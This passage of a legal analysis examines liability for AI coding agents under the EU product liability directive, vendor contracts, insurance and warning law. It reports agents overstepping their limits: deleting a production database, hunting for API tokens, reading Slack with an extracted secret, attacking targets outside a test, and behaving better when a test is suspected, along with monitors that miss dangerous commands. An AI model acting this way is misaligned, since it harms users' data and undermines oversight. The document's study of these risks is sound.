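The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, apply this definition to AI systems and to software that users access through the cloud or rent as a service. The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

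The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covers only products marketed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction published in May 2026 fixed this. Agents already on sale stay under the old rules unless a software update substantially modifies them, in which case the new rules apply to the modified version. Replacing the underlying model might count as a substantial modification if it increases the danger and changes the agent's performance in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment.

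Under the directive, only natural persons, not companies, have a right to compensation. They can claim for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property other than the product itself, and for the destruction or corruption of data. Property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for professional purposes, but data is excluded if it has any professional use.

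Suppose an agent wipes the laptop of a self-employed photographer. She can claim for family pictures, including the cost of restoring them, but not for pictures taken for clients. If a family portrait also appears in her professional portfolio, she cannot claim for it. If the agent ruined the laptop itself, she could claim for it provided she also used it privately. If she can restore the family pictures from a backup at no cost, she may have no material loss.

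The European Union directive does not specify whose use of the data counts. If a photo-storage company's agent deletes customers' family albums, the lost data was for the customers' private use but was also part of the company's business. The directive's aim of protecting natural persons favours the customers. A person whose car reservation disappears has a weaker claim, because the reservation is also the rental firm's business record. The inconvenience and extra expense would probably count as pure economic loss, which the directive's recitals exclude as an independent ground for liability.

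### How the directive helps an individual prove a claim

Once an individual who has suffered a covered loss presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. The vendor may have to compile the evidence into a form she can understand, and can also demand evidence from her, such as her prompts and settings.

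She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect if the vendor fails to disclose what it should, or if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. An agent that deletes a folder it was told to leave alone might be comparable, though a vendor would reply that everyone knows language models make mistakes. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works internally. The vendor can rebut each of these presumptions.

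The recitals also state that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. A vendor can still avoid liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. That defence looks difficult for accidental deletions, because news outlets had reported them more than a year before the directive's start date.

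The rules on shared liability may matter most in disputes between vendors and expert users. If the agent vendor and the model developer are both liable for the same damage, the injured individual can claim the full amount from either. The model developer can avoid liability if it proves that the design of the vendor's product caused the defect. An injured person's own negligence can reduce her compensation, but a third party's conduct cannot. So if the photo-storage company carelessly gave a defective agent a powerful token, the vendor could not use that carelessness to reduce what it owed the customers and would have to seek a contribution from the company under national law. A contract cannot limit what the vendor owes the injured person either.

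### Why an expert business user gains little

If PocketOS were an EU company, it could use almost none of these rules. It is not a natural person, its database served professional purposes, and its lost revenue would be economic loss. A self-employed developer is a natural person but still could not claim for data used professionally. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly says that companies selling agents under their own brand become liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

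A business may benefit indirectly, because the directive allows someone who has taken over an injured person's rights to bring the claim. A company or insurer that compensates customers for lost private data might therefore recover the payment from the vendor. Otherwise, a business depends on contract and national law about fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, for companies as well as individuals, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while centre-right members opposed more regulation.

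Individuals may also have to wait, depending on where they live. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on 9 December and covers privately used data, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) found that no government bill had reached Austria's parliament.

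The delay matters because an EU directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. If a state is late, a claimant must rely on existing national law or try to claim against the state for its delay. Judges should interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. National versions may also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose an easier test for claimants who struggle with technical proof, and it is unclear whether the directive allows that.

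The table lists the likely claims against the vendor, except where it names another defendant. The EU column assumes that the new rules apply to the product and that the member state has adopted them.

| Claimant | Loss | Route in the US | Route in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business user | Lost revenue | Contract; tort usually fails unless the agent damaged other property | Contract or national fault law |
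| Business user | Deleted business data | Contract; tort only if the court treats the data as other property | Contract or national fault law |
| User's business customer | Lost revenue | Contract with the user; tort against the vendor usually fails | Contract with the user; national fault law |
| Individual | Deleted private data | Contract, if there is one; tort if the data counts as property | The directive |
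| Individual | Financial loss alone | Contract, if there is one; tort usually fails | Contract or national law, outside the directive |
| Anyone physically injured | Injury and resulting costs | Negligence; strict liability if the agent is a product | The directive |

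## Reading what the contract and the insurance already allocate

The contract between a vendor and a business customer usually determines who bears most of the loss, before anyone argues about defects or warnings. This is partly because the economic loss rule leaves purely financial losses to contract, and partly because vendors write their liability limits to cover tort claims. Anysphere, which makes Cursor (now renamed Grok Build), sells to companies under a *Master Services Agreement* that limits liability "under any legal or equitable theory", including negligence and strict liability. A customer who gets around the economic loss rule by persuading a judge that deleted data is property therefore still faces the same limit. US courts generally enforce such clauses between businesses, reasoning that the buyer could have insured itself or bought elsewhere.

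### Finding the right version

Vendors revise their terms and often sell the same agent under two different sets. A company without a master agreement uses Cursor under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which are less generous than the master agreement. Which set PocketOS had accepted is not public. Schneider (2025) reports in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Cursor changed its terms on 19 June 2025, adding a list of AI models' weaknesses and a statement that users bear all risks of using its suggestions. The PocketOS deletion happened ten months later.

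Contract revisions normally don't affect earlier disputes, but there are exceptions. Under Anysphere's master agreement, most updates will not affect disputes that arose before them, yet the clause choosing Texas law and Texas courts covers "pending and future disputes" regardless of when the conduct occurred. A customer with an older claim could use the first provision to resist the second.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, override its business agreement wherever the two conflict. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a business agreement updated on 1 December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2026. It replaced OpenAI's agreement of May 2025, but a July 2026 capture by ConductAtlas shows the same exceptions to the liability cap.

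The table compares these terms with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the Commercial Agreement of Replit (2026), the latter from a mirrored copy.

| Terms | Version | Warranty of performance | Cap on the vendor's liability | Exceptions to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, master agreement | Undated; online 4 December 2026 | Works substantially as documented | 12 months' fees | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities |
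| Anysphere, self-serve terms | Undated; online 1 September 2026 | None | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | Undated; online 23 November 2026 | None | 12 months' fees | Indemnities |
| OpenAI, services agreement | May 2025, since replaced | Works materially as documented | 12 months' fees | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities |
| Replit, commercial agreement | 26 February 2026 | Works materially as documented | 12 months' fees | None |

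Hosting providers also set contract terms. Railway's summary of its *Terms of Service* lists a cap on damages, a duty on customers to defend Railway against certain claims, and arbitration. Larger customers come under its *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026), last updated on 29 January.

### What a cap leaves of a $100,000 loss

Suppose an agent causes a $100,000 loss at a company that pays $2,400 a year for it, and the vendor is wholly at fault. Under a cap of twelve months' fees, the company could recover at most $2,400. Under Anysphere's self-serve terms, it could recover at most $1,200. If the company had subscribed only two months before the loss, at $200 a month, it could recover at most $400 under either cap.

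The customer may get even less than that, because the contracts also exclude whole types of loss. Suppose $70,000 of the loss is missed revenue, $20,000 is the value of unrecoverable data, and $10,000 is overtime for staff who rebuilt other records by hand. Anysphere's master agreement excludes lost data, revenue and profits, "whether direct or indirect", which leaves only the overtime, and Anysphere could argue that this is a loss of data as well.

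Proof of gross negligence would help this customer less than it might appear from the table. It removes the cap in Anysphere's master agreement, but the separate exclusion of lost data and revenue has no exception for gross negligence. Read literally, the agreement would let the customer recover at most $10,000, up from $2,400. In OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, gross negligence removes both the cap and the exclusion, so the customer could pursue the full $100,000.

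Customers can recover the least when the feature that failed was a beta (trial) version. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap liability for beta services at $1,000 or twelve months' fees, whichever is *less*, and Anysphere accepts no liability for its own. A lawyer should check whether the vendor labelled the feature a beta when the accident happened.

Customers with bargaining power can change these figures. In Anysphere's master agreement, a signed order form takes precedence over the standard text, so they can write a higher cap into the order form.

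### Clauses that make the customer responsible for the agent

OpenAI's service terms specifically cover "dots", its personal agents, and related features. The customer decides what access, authority and instructions to give them, is responsible for the actions they take "on your behalf", and must provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. Anthropic and Replit rely on older, broader wording that makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. Replit's documentation adds that when the agent proposes a sensitive action, "the human-in-the-loop step is yours". Hosting companies are moving in the same direction. Vercel, a competitor of Railway, has revised its terms to address actions that AI takes on a customer's account, including third-party AI tools the customer has connected.

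The effect of such clauses depends on what "responsible" means. It could mean only that the customer is liable to outsiders, and to the vendor for misuse of the account. It could also mean that the customer gives up any claim against the vendor for a faulty product, which is a much larger concession. A customer who had forbidden a deletion can also argue that the agent was not acting on the customer's behalf when it made the deletion. Courts often read an unclear clause against the company that wrote it. Anthropic tries to avoid this with a term stating that neither party counts as the drafter.

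Anysphere's clause on automatic execution is more specific. A customer who enables the feature that runs code without manual review assumes "all risks", including data loss. PocketOS's approval setting, which is still unknown, therefore matters to the contract as well as to the account of what happened. The clause applies to a customer who *enables* the feature, and Anysphere promises to label it clearly. If the product arrived with automatic execution switched on, or the label was vague, the customer has a good argument against applying the clause. Texas law may provide another, because its courts expect a release of a company from its own negligence to be express and conspicuous. The automatic-execution clause does not mention Anysphere's negligence, although the general limit on liability does.

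Anysphere and Railway both make customers responsible for backups. Anysphere's clause covers content that the customer submits to Cursor, which may not include a production database on another company's servers. Railway's enterprise agreement covers anything the customer stores with Railway and says that Railway should not be the only place it is kept. If PocketOS agreed to those terms, the clause would weaken its claim against Railway, because its recent backups were in the volume that the agent deleted.

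### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to pay when an outsider sues the other party. All four vendors promise to defend business customers against claims that the product infringes intellectual property, such as a claim that generated code violates a copyright. None of these indemnities covers a claim that the agent destroyed somebody's data. If the car rental firms sued PocketOS over the weekend they lost, PocketOS could not use Cursor's indemnity to recover the money it had to pay.

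Replit's agreement also requires the customer to defend Replit against any third-party claim that the customer's use of the platform "violates applicable law or harms a third party". Suppose a Replit agent deletes a shop's order records and one of the shop's suppliers sues Replit. Replit could ask the shop to pay for the defence and any judgment. The twelve-month cap limits only Replit's liability, so the shop's liability has no equivalent limit. The shop would reply that Replit's agent caused the harm, not the shop's use of the platform. A business should settle before signing whether the clause covers harm caused by the agent.

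### When the terms fail

Gross negligence is the exception most likely to matter, because some states refuse to enforce advance releases of liability for it, even if the contract doesn't exclude it. California's Supreme Court ruled this way in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), after a disabled child drowned at a city summer camp. It described gross negligence as a lack of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. California law governs Replit's agreement and Anthropic's contracts with US customers, though how far a ruling about a summer camp extends to business software is arguable. In 2025 the same court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* that a contract cannot cap damages for wilful injury, but businesses may still limit liability for an ordinary breach of contract. A single bad tool call would not amount to gross negligence. A customer would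 have a stronger case with internal reports showing that the vendor knew of repeated deletions and still shipped the agent without an approval step.

Businesses seldom escape a contract term by arguing unconscionability, the rule against grossly unfair terms. California courts look for unfairness both in how the parties made the contract and in what it contains. A farming company succeeded with this argument in *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), after it bought a tomato-sorting system that could not handle its crop. The seller had disclaimed its warranties and excluded consequential losses in a printed form that the company had no real chance to negotiate. A small firm that clicked through an agent vendor's terms could compare itself to the farming company, but a software company that regularly reviews such terms would find that argument harder to make.

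Consumers have more protection. Some US states restrict disclaimers of implied warranties, the basic promises of quality that the law adds to a sale, and EU law makes unfair standard terms unenforceable against consumers. German courts also review standard terms between businesses, and do not let a company use them to exclude liability for its own gross negligence. This review may not help a German business that buys from Anthropic, because Anthropic's terms for business customers in the European Economic Area specify Irish law and arbitration in Dublin.

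Lawyers often argue that a limited remedy has "failed of its essential purpose", a phrase from the Uniform Commercial Code, the sales law that nearly every US state has adopted and that courts often apply to software. Typically, a seller has promised only to repair a machine and then can't. A cap on damages does not fail in that way, because the vendor can always pay the capped amount. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1980), a federal appeals court found that a repair remedy for a computer system had failed, but still enforced the separate exclusion of consequential losses. The agent vendors also write into their terms that their limits survive such a failure.

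A customer has a stronger claim when the vendor has made a specific promise. Under the Code, a factual statement about a product that forms part of the bargain is an express warranty, and a general disclaimer cannot simply cancel it. "Asks for approval before every command that deletes data" is a factual statement that can be checked against a log, whereas "Built for serious teams" is sales talk. Anysphere's and Replit's agreements both contain a clause making the written contract the entire agreement, which tends to exclude earlier advertisements. But Anysphere, Replit and OpenAI (in its May 2025 agreement) warrant that the product will work broadly as documented. A customer should therefore search the manual for a safeguard that did not operate before turning to the advertising.

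The cap still limits what the customer can recover for breach of that warranty. To recover more, the customer would have to prove something like fraud, meaning that the vendor knew a claim was false and the customer relied on it. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Italian Cowboy Partners v. Prudential* (2011) that a standard entire-agreement clause does not bar a claim of fraudulent inducement unless the parties also clearly disclaimed reliance. Crane's remark that he thought PocketOS was protected would be relevant, but he would have to identify the statement that led him to think so.

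These limits don't bind anyone who didn't sign the contract. A patient injured because an agent deleted her allergy record can claim her full damages from the vendor, whatever the clinic agreed to. It is less clear whether the limits protect the model developer. Anysphere's master agreement disclaims warranties on behalf of its "Key Technology Providers", which include its AI model suppliers, but its liability cap names only the two parties and their affiliates. If PocketOS sued Anthropic over the model inside Cursor, the cap would not clearly protect Anthropic, though the economic loss rule would be the larger obstacle to the claim.

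### Generative-AI exclusions in general liability policies

The contract usually leaves the loss with the customer, so whether anyone else pays often depends on the customer's insurance. Commercial general liability insurance, which most US businesses carry, covers claims by other people for bodily injury, property damage and some other wrongs, such as defamation. It does not cover the policyholder's own lost revenue.

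Many US insurers use standard forms from Verisk, whose optional exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. The broadest version removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. This definition fits the language model inside an agent, even when the harm came from a command the agent ran rather than from text a person read. Because each insurer chooses whether to add an exclusion, two companies that have the same accident may have different cover.

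The new exclusions change little for a deleted database, because the standard form already provides that electronic data is not tangible property and separately excludes damages for lost data. They matter more when an agent causes physical harm. If an agent controlling a warehouse's loading doors closed one on a visiting driver, an ordinary policy might cover the driver's claim, but a policy with the broad exclusion probably would not.

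Professional policies can contain exclusions too. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced wording for several types of professional policy that excludes claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. This could be the more serious gap for a software company like PocketOS, because its professional policy is the one that would normally cover it if its own customers sued.

### Cyber policies and policies written for agents

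The first place for a business to look for cover for its own deleted data is its cyber policy. These policies can pay to restore data and replace lost income, but only if the cause matches the wording. Some require a security failure, such as a break-in. An agent's use of a working token from the company's own files does not easily count as one, although the company can argue that nobody authorised the use. Broader policies also cover "system failure", an unplanned outage without an attacker, and some extend this to outages at a supplier such as a cloud host. Most cover for lost income starts only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours. PocketOS's disruption would have lasted longer than that.

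Specialist insurers now sell policies that directly cover AI failures, but what triggers a payout varies. Munich Re has insured AI developers' performance guarantees since 2018, which lets a developer promise a result that it would otherwise disclaim. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when a system performs below an expected level. This trigger suits a chatbot whose accuracy slips from 95 to 85 percent better than a coding agent that behaves as expected for months and then deletes a database, because a single disaster may not lower the agent's measured performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a US start-up, links insurance for agents to certification under its own standard, AIUC-1. A buyer should ask whether the policy covers a single unauthorised action, whether it pays for the user's own loss or only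 for claims by others, and whether the insured is the vendor or the user.

Insurers also set conditions. Cyber applications commonly ask about multi-factor authentication, limits on privileged accounts, and separate, tested backups. AIUC-1 requires technical testing of the agent and controls on what it can do. A wrong answer on an application can put coverage at risk. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the policyholder had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the parties then agreed to cancel it. A company that declares separate backups but actually keeps them in the same volume as the live data could face a similar dispute. Policies also require prompt notice, and usually the insurer's consent before the company admits fault or settles, so a founder should call the insurer before posting a detailed account on X.

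An insurer that pays for a loss can usually take over the policyholder's claim against whoever caused it, but it gets no better claim than the policyholder had. If a cyber insurer paid the whole $100,000 in the earlier example, it could recover at most $2,400 from the vendor unless one of the exceptions applied.

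## Testing whether the vendor's warning was adequate

A contract does not settle every claim. The patient whose allergy record a clinic's agent deleted never signed one. A court may refuse to enforce a contract's liability cap, and a customer who alleges gross negligence has to show how much the vendor knew. In these cases, the next issue is what the vendor told users about the danger.

The Restatement (Third) treats a product as defective if a reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Negligence law applies much the same test to the seller's conduct. A seller can fail both tests even if it gave a warning. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), a law firm's advice to defendants, predicts that these claims will depend on how visible a warning was, when it appeared and how often.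 The firm also notes that courts had not yet adopted any general duty for AI companies.

A decision-maker can take the test in this order:

1. Did the vendor know of the danger, or should it have known?
2. Did the warning name the danger and how severe it could be?
3. Did it reach the right person at a moment when that person could act on it?
4. Did the vendor's marketing undercut it?
5. Would a better warning have changed what the user did?

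The claimant has to succeed on the first and last questions. On the other three, a single serious failing can make a warning inadequate.

### What the vendor knew

Courts hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, a rule best known from the asbestos case *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973). A vendor therefore can't avoid the duty to warn by never testing its agent or by ignoring what others have published.

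The large developers would struggle to claim they didn't know that agents can exceed their instructions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of such cases. One agent deleted branches on a shared code server after misreading a request. Another tried to change the structure of a production database. A third hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other API tokens, which is close to what happened at PocketOS. Anthropic adds that it had documented this overeager behaviour in the system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that PocketOS's agent was running. OpenAI also tests for the problem, and its system card for the GPT-5.6 models has a section called "Avoiding Accidental Data-Destructive Actions".

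What Cursor's maker knew is not public. But it sells a product built on these models, so a court would probably expect it to read their system cards.

A log like Anthropic's can help a plaintiff's lawyer as well as engineers. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. The words "should have known" reduce that disincentive, because a vendor that avoids investigating a risk can still be held liable. But a plaintiff will usually find it easier to prove what a company wrote down than what it should have discovered.

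### What the vendors' tests measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports two tests that bear on autonomous failures. In the first, OpenAI placed models in realistic workplace software, such as email and project management tools, and made mistakes likely by using ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task could still be completed safely. With the default instructions, which tell the model when to ask the user for approval, GPT-6 Astra produced an unintended outcome in 3.0 percent of cases, compared with 8.0 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These outcomes included unauthorised purchases and leaked data. The rate of destructive actions was 0.0 percent for both models.

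In the second test, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to agents, kept the earlier conversation fixed and had each model produce a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitoring system then flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged turn, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

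OpenAI defines this level of severity as misbehaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". That definition would strongly support a plaintiff's argument that users needed to be warned about such misbehaviour.

Anthropic published comparable figures in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the card's findings, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0 percent of a test of destructive actions in production, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2 percent and Mythos Preview failed 0.8 percent. So Anthropic had reported a failure rate of about one in twelve for Opus 4.6, the model involved, seventeen days before PocketOS lost its database.

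| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in production | Claude Opus 4.6: 8.2% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.8% |
| Workplace tasks designed to invite mistakes, any unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol: 8.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 3.0% |
| The same workplace tasks, destructive actions only | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.0% |
| Simulated turns from staff coding tasks, serious misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.135% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.063% |

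Astra's rate is almost fifty times higher on the workplace tasks than on the coding tasks, mainly because OpenAI filled the workplace set with traps and drew the coding tasks from ordinary work. Neither rate is the probability that a customer's agent will delete a database on a given day.

A test with zero failures doesn't rule out rare ones. If an agent's true failure rate were one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks would finish without a failure about nine times in ten. In 9.6 percent of the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI also found signs in Astra's written reasoning that it suspected a test, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so the improvement is probably real even if the exact rates are uncertain.

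### A general caution and a stated rate

AI products often display a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". This is true, but it covers everything from a misspelled variable to the loss of every customer record. Similarly, a pressure cooker booklet with only the warning "cooking can be dangerous" would be accurate but leave the cook unaware of the trapped steam.

A better warning names the danger. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals. Readers can learn from this what might happen, but not how often, because "sometimes" is too vague.

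That difference affects what a sensible user does. Suppose an agent breaks a rule once in every 10,000 risky tasks, and a team runs 12,500 such tasks a year, or 50 each working day. The chance that the team gets through the year without a breach is 0.9999^12,500, or about 0.29, so it has about a 71 percent chance of at least one. A freelancer who runs 100 such tasks has about a 1 percent chance.

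The figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that failure on one task doesn't make failure on another more likely. But the warning "AI can make mistakes" gives the team and the freelancer the same information, even though the team should plan for a breach, with separate backups and narrow credentials, and the freelancer might reasonably accept the risk.

Vendors can reasonably reply that no single rate is correct. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 percent of OpenAI's workplace tests without the instructions on when to ask for approval, and in 7.4 percent with them. The UK AI Security Institute found an even larger effect when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra went outside the exercise and attacked targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they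 more explicitly disallowed it. A rate measured in the vendor's setup could badly mislead a customer with different instructions, tools and permissions.

That is a reason to state the test conditions along with the failure rate. US drug labels already list how often side effects occurred in trials and include a caution that rates in practice may differ. An agent vendor could likewise publish the result, describe the test, and list the settings that made failures more or less common. Individual users can't work this out for themselves, because they may not see a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks until it destroys something.

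### A clause in the terms

A contract clause can bind a customer who never read it and still be a poor warning, because a warning has to inform somebody. The person who accepts a company's software terms is often not the developer who later connects the agent to a live system.

Anysphere's clause on automatic execution mentions data loss, but it could be clearer about how the loss might happen. A developer could accept that unreviewed code may have bugs without realising that the agent might look for a key to an unrelated system and use it. The timing is also poor, since months can pass between accepting the terms and switching the feature on. Anysphere's promise to label the feature clearly could fix that, so a decision-maker would want a screenshot of the label from the version in use.

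### A system card or documentation page

System cards have much better content. They name particular dangers and give rates, and the Astra card includes short accounts of individual failures. But few of the people at risk are likely to read them, because they are long technical documents covering everything from mental health conversations to cyberattacks, and the developer publishes them separately from the product. A Cursor customer would have to know which company's model the agent was running and then find the card for that version.

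Even someone who looks for a warning in a card can miss it because of how the card is organised. In the summary of Anthropic's June card, the paragraph headed "Agentic safety" is about malicious attacks. The sentence about reckless or destructive actions appears under "Alignment assessment", a term that means little to most business users. The "Agentic safety" paragraph in the summary for the next version, Mythos 5.1, likewise covers malicious use, influence campaigns and prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in material that an agent reads).

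Documentation pages are closer to the user's work, but a developer may open them only when something isn't working. Crane's complaint that Railway buried its warning about backups was about placement, since the wording was plain. A card or documentation page is therefore often better evidence that the vendor knew of a danger than that the user did, unless the user's expertise means they should have known anyway.

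### An approval prompt on the screen

An approval prompt has the best timing of any warning because it appears just before the action, and it also shows the command. Yet Anthropic's own figures suggest that it often fails as a warning. The company first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 percent by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment to find out what people do when a command is dangerous.

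A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after seeing 50 or more prompts.

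People respond less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. A user who sees many harmless prompts learns that clicking "approve" is safe, and may no longer be reading them when one matters.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The testers had none of their own code at stake, and a founder might read more carefully when a command is about to run on the company's production database. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing manual approval with "auto mode", in which a second model reviews commands and blocks those it judges dangerous. In the same experiment, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. But the testers' lack of a stake was the same throughout, so the drop from 17 to 5 percent *within* a session is harder to explain that way.

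These findings weaken a vendor's argument that the user saw the command and approved it. An approval is strong evidence if it was the only one that day and the prompt plainly stated that the command would permanently delete production data, but much weaker if it was the user's sixtieth that afternoon and the prompt showed a line of code. A vendor that has measured habituation will also find it hard to argue that it expected users to read each prompt carefully.

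Users contribute to the problem by switching prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that almost half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands automatically. Users who turn off a prompt can't complain that it failed to appear, but they can still ask what the vendor told them when they turned it off. Claude Code's option for skipping prompts is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, so users can tell from the name that a danger exists but not what it is.

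In auto mode, if the reviewing model misses a dangerous command, the command runs and the user sees no warning. That happened with 11 percent of the commands in the experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the miss rate was 17 percent. Any warning about the remaining risk therefore has to come earlier, when the session starts or when somebody first gives the agent access to something valuable.

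### Marketing that undercuts the warning

A seller can cancel out an adequate warning by overpromoting the product. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), California's Supreme Court held that a jury could find that a drug company's promotion of an antibiotic had undone its printed warnings to doctors. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that describes the danger in a system card but advertises the agent as something users can leave unattended.

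When OpenAI launched Astra, it told customers they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". It cited a test in which the earlier model went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. The system card describes the same kind of test and cautions that a zero result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings. A customer who relied on the announcement without reading that caution could argue that the marketing undercut the warning. OpenAI could answer that "greater confidence" compares Astra with the earlier model, and that the comparison is accurate.

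Anthropic's promotion of auto mode raises a similar issue. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents frequent approval requests as a drawback because "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". The August announcement also recommends auto mode for tasks that run for hours. Near its end, it advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Both pieces of advice make sense if the user can tell in advance which tasks are high-stakes. PocketOS's agent was doing routine work in staging, so a warning limited to production changes might not have alerted anyone at the company to the risk.

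As with express warranties, specific statements matter more than general ones, and Arnold & Porter expects defendants to rely on that distinction. A developer learns little from "our most aligned model" about whether to keep a token in a file, whereas someone who reads that an agent is "safe to leave unattended" might well stop watching it.

### Whether a better warning would have changed anything

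A claimant who proves that the warning was inadequate must also show that a better one would probably have prevented the harm. Many states, including Texas, presume that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning, so the vendor must produce evidence that the user would not have. California courts have not adopted that presumption.

The claimant should begin by writing out the missing warning. For PocketOS, it might read: "If the agent meets an authentication error, it may search your files for other keys and use them. Keep keys to live systems where it cannot read them." Crane could have acted on that by moving one file. He has said that the company would never have stored the token there had it known what the token could do, which supports his case. But he said this after the loss, when anybody would say the same, and he was referring to Railway's token, not Cursor's agent.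 Evidence from before the loss would be more persuasive, such as a record that PocketOS had changed its settings after an earlier security notice. If the company had ignored a near miss the month before, the vendor would have good reason to doubt that another warning would have helped.

The warning must also address the risk that caused the harm. The developer who lost 48,000 files would gain little from proving that Anthropic should have publicised how often agents disobey instructions, because the damage came from a bug in a script that the agent wrote for a job he had given it. Advice to keep a copy elsewhere before letting an agent delete anything would fit his case much better. The injured patient never used the agent, so the issue in her case is what the clinic would have done with a better warning.

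A founder who never opened the terms of service can't easily claim that different wording in them would have saved the database. Users who ignored the warnings they had must argue about placement instead, for example that the warning belonged on the screen where the agent first gained access to a production system.

Vendors rightly object that longer warnings go unread. Courts also recognise that a long list of minor dangers can bury the serious one, and the habituation figures support this. But a better warning can be shorter or appear less often. Users rejected only 3 percent of Anthropic's individual permission requests, but 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, so the comparison isn't a clean test of vigilance. It does suggest that people engage more with an occasional request to approve a whole plan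 than with repeated requests to run individual commands. A vendor could therefore ask once, in plain language, before an agent's first irreversible action on a live system. A warning does not excuse a seller from adopting a reasonable safer design, so whether the vendor should have prevented the action altogether is a separate issue.

### Warnings after an update

Unlike a pressure cooker, an agent can change overnight after a user has adopted it, because the vendor can replace the model or alter a default. The user's experience with the old version may then be misleading. Willison (2026) describes a harmless example in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*. Willison, an experienced developer, asked Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 to find the cause of an unwanted scrollbar and left his computer. When he returned, it was opening browser windows, though he had not told it to use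 browser automation and had been fairly sure that it couldn't control a window that way.

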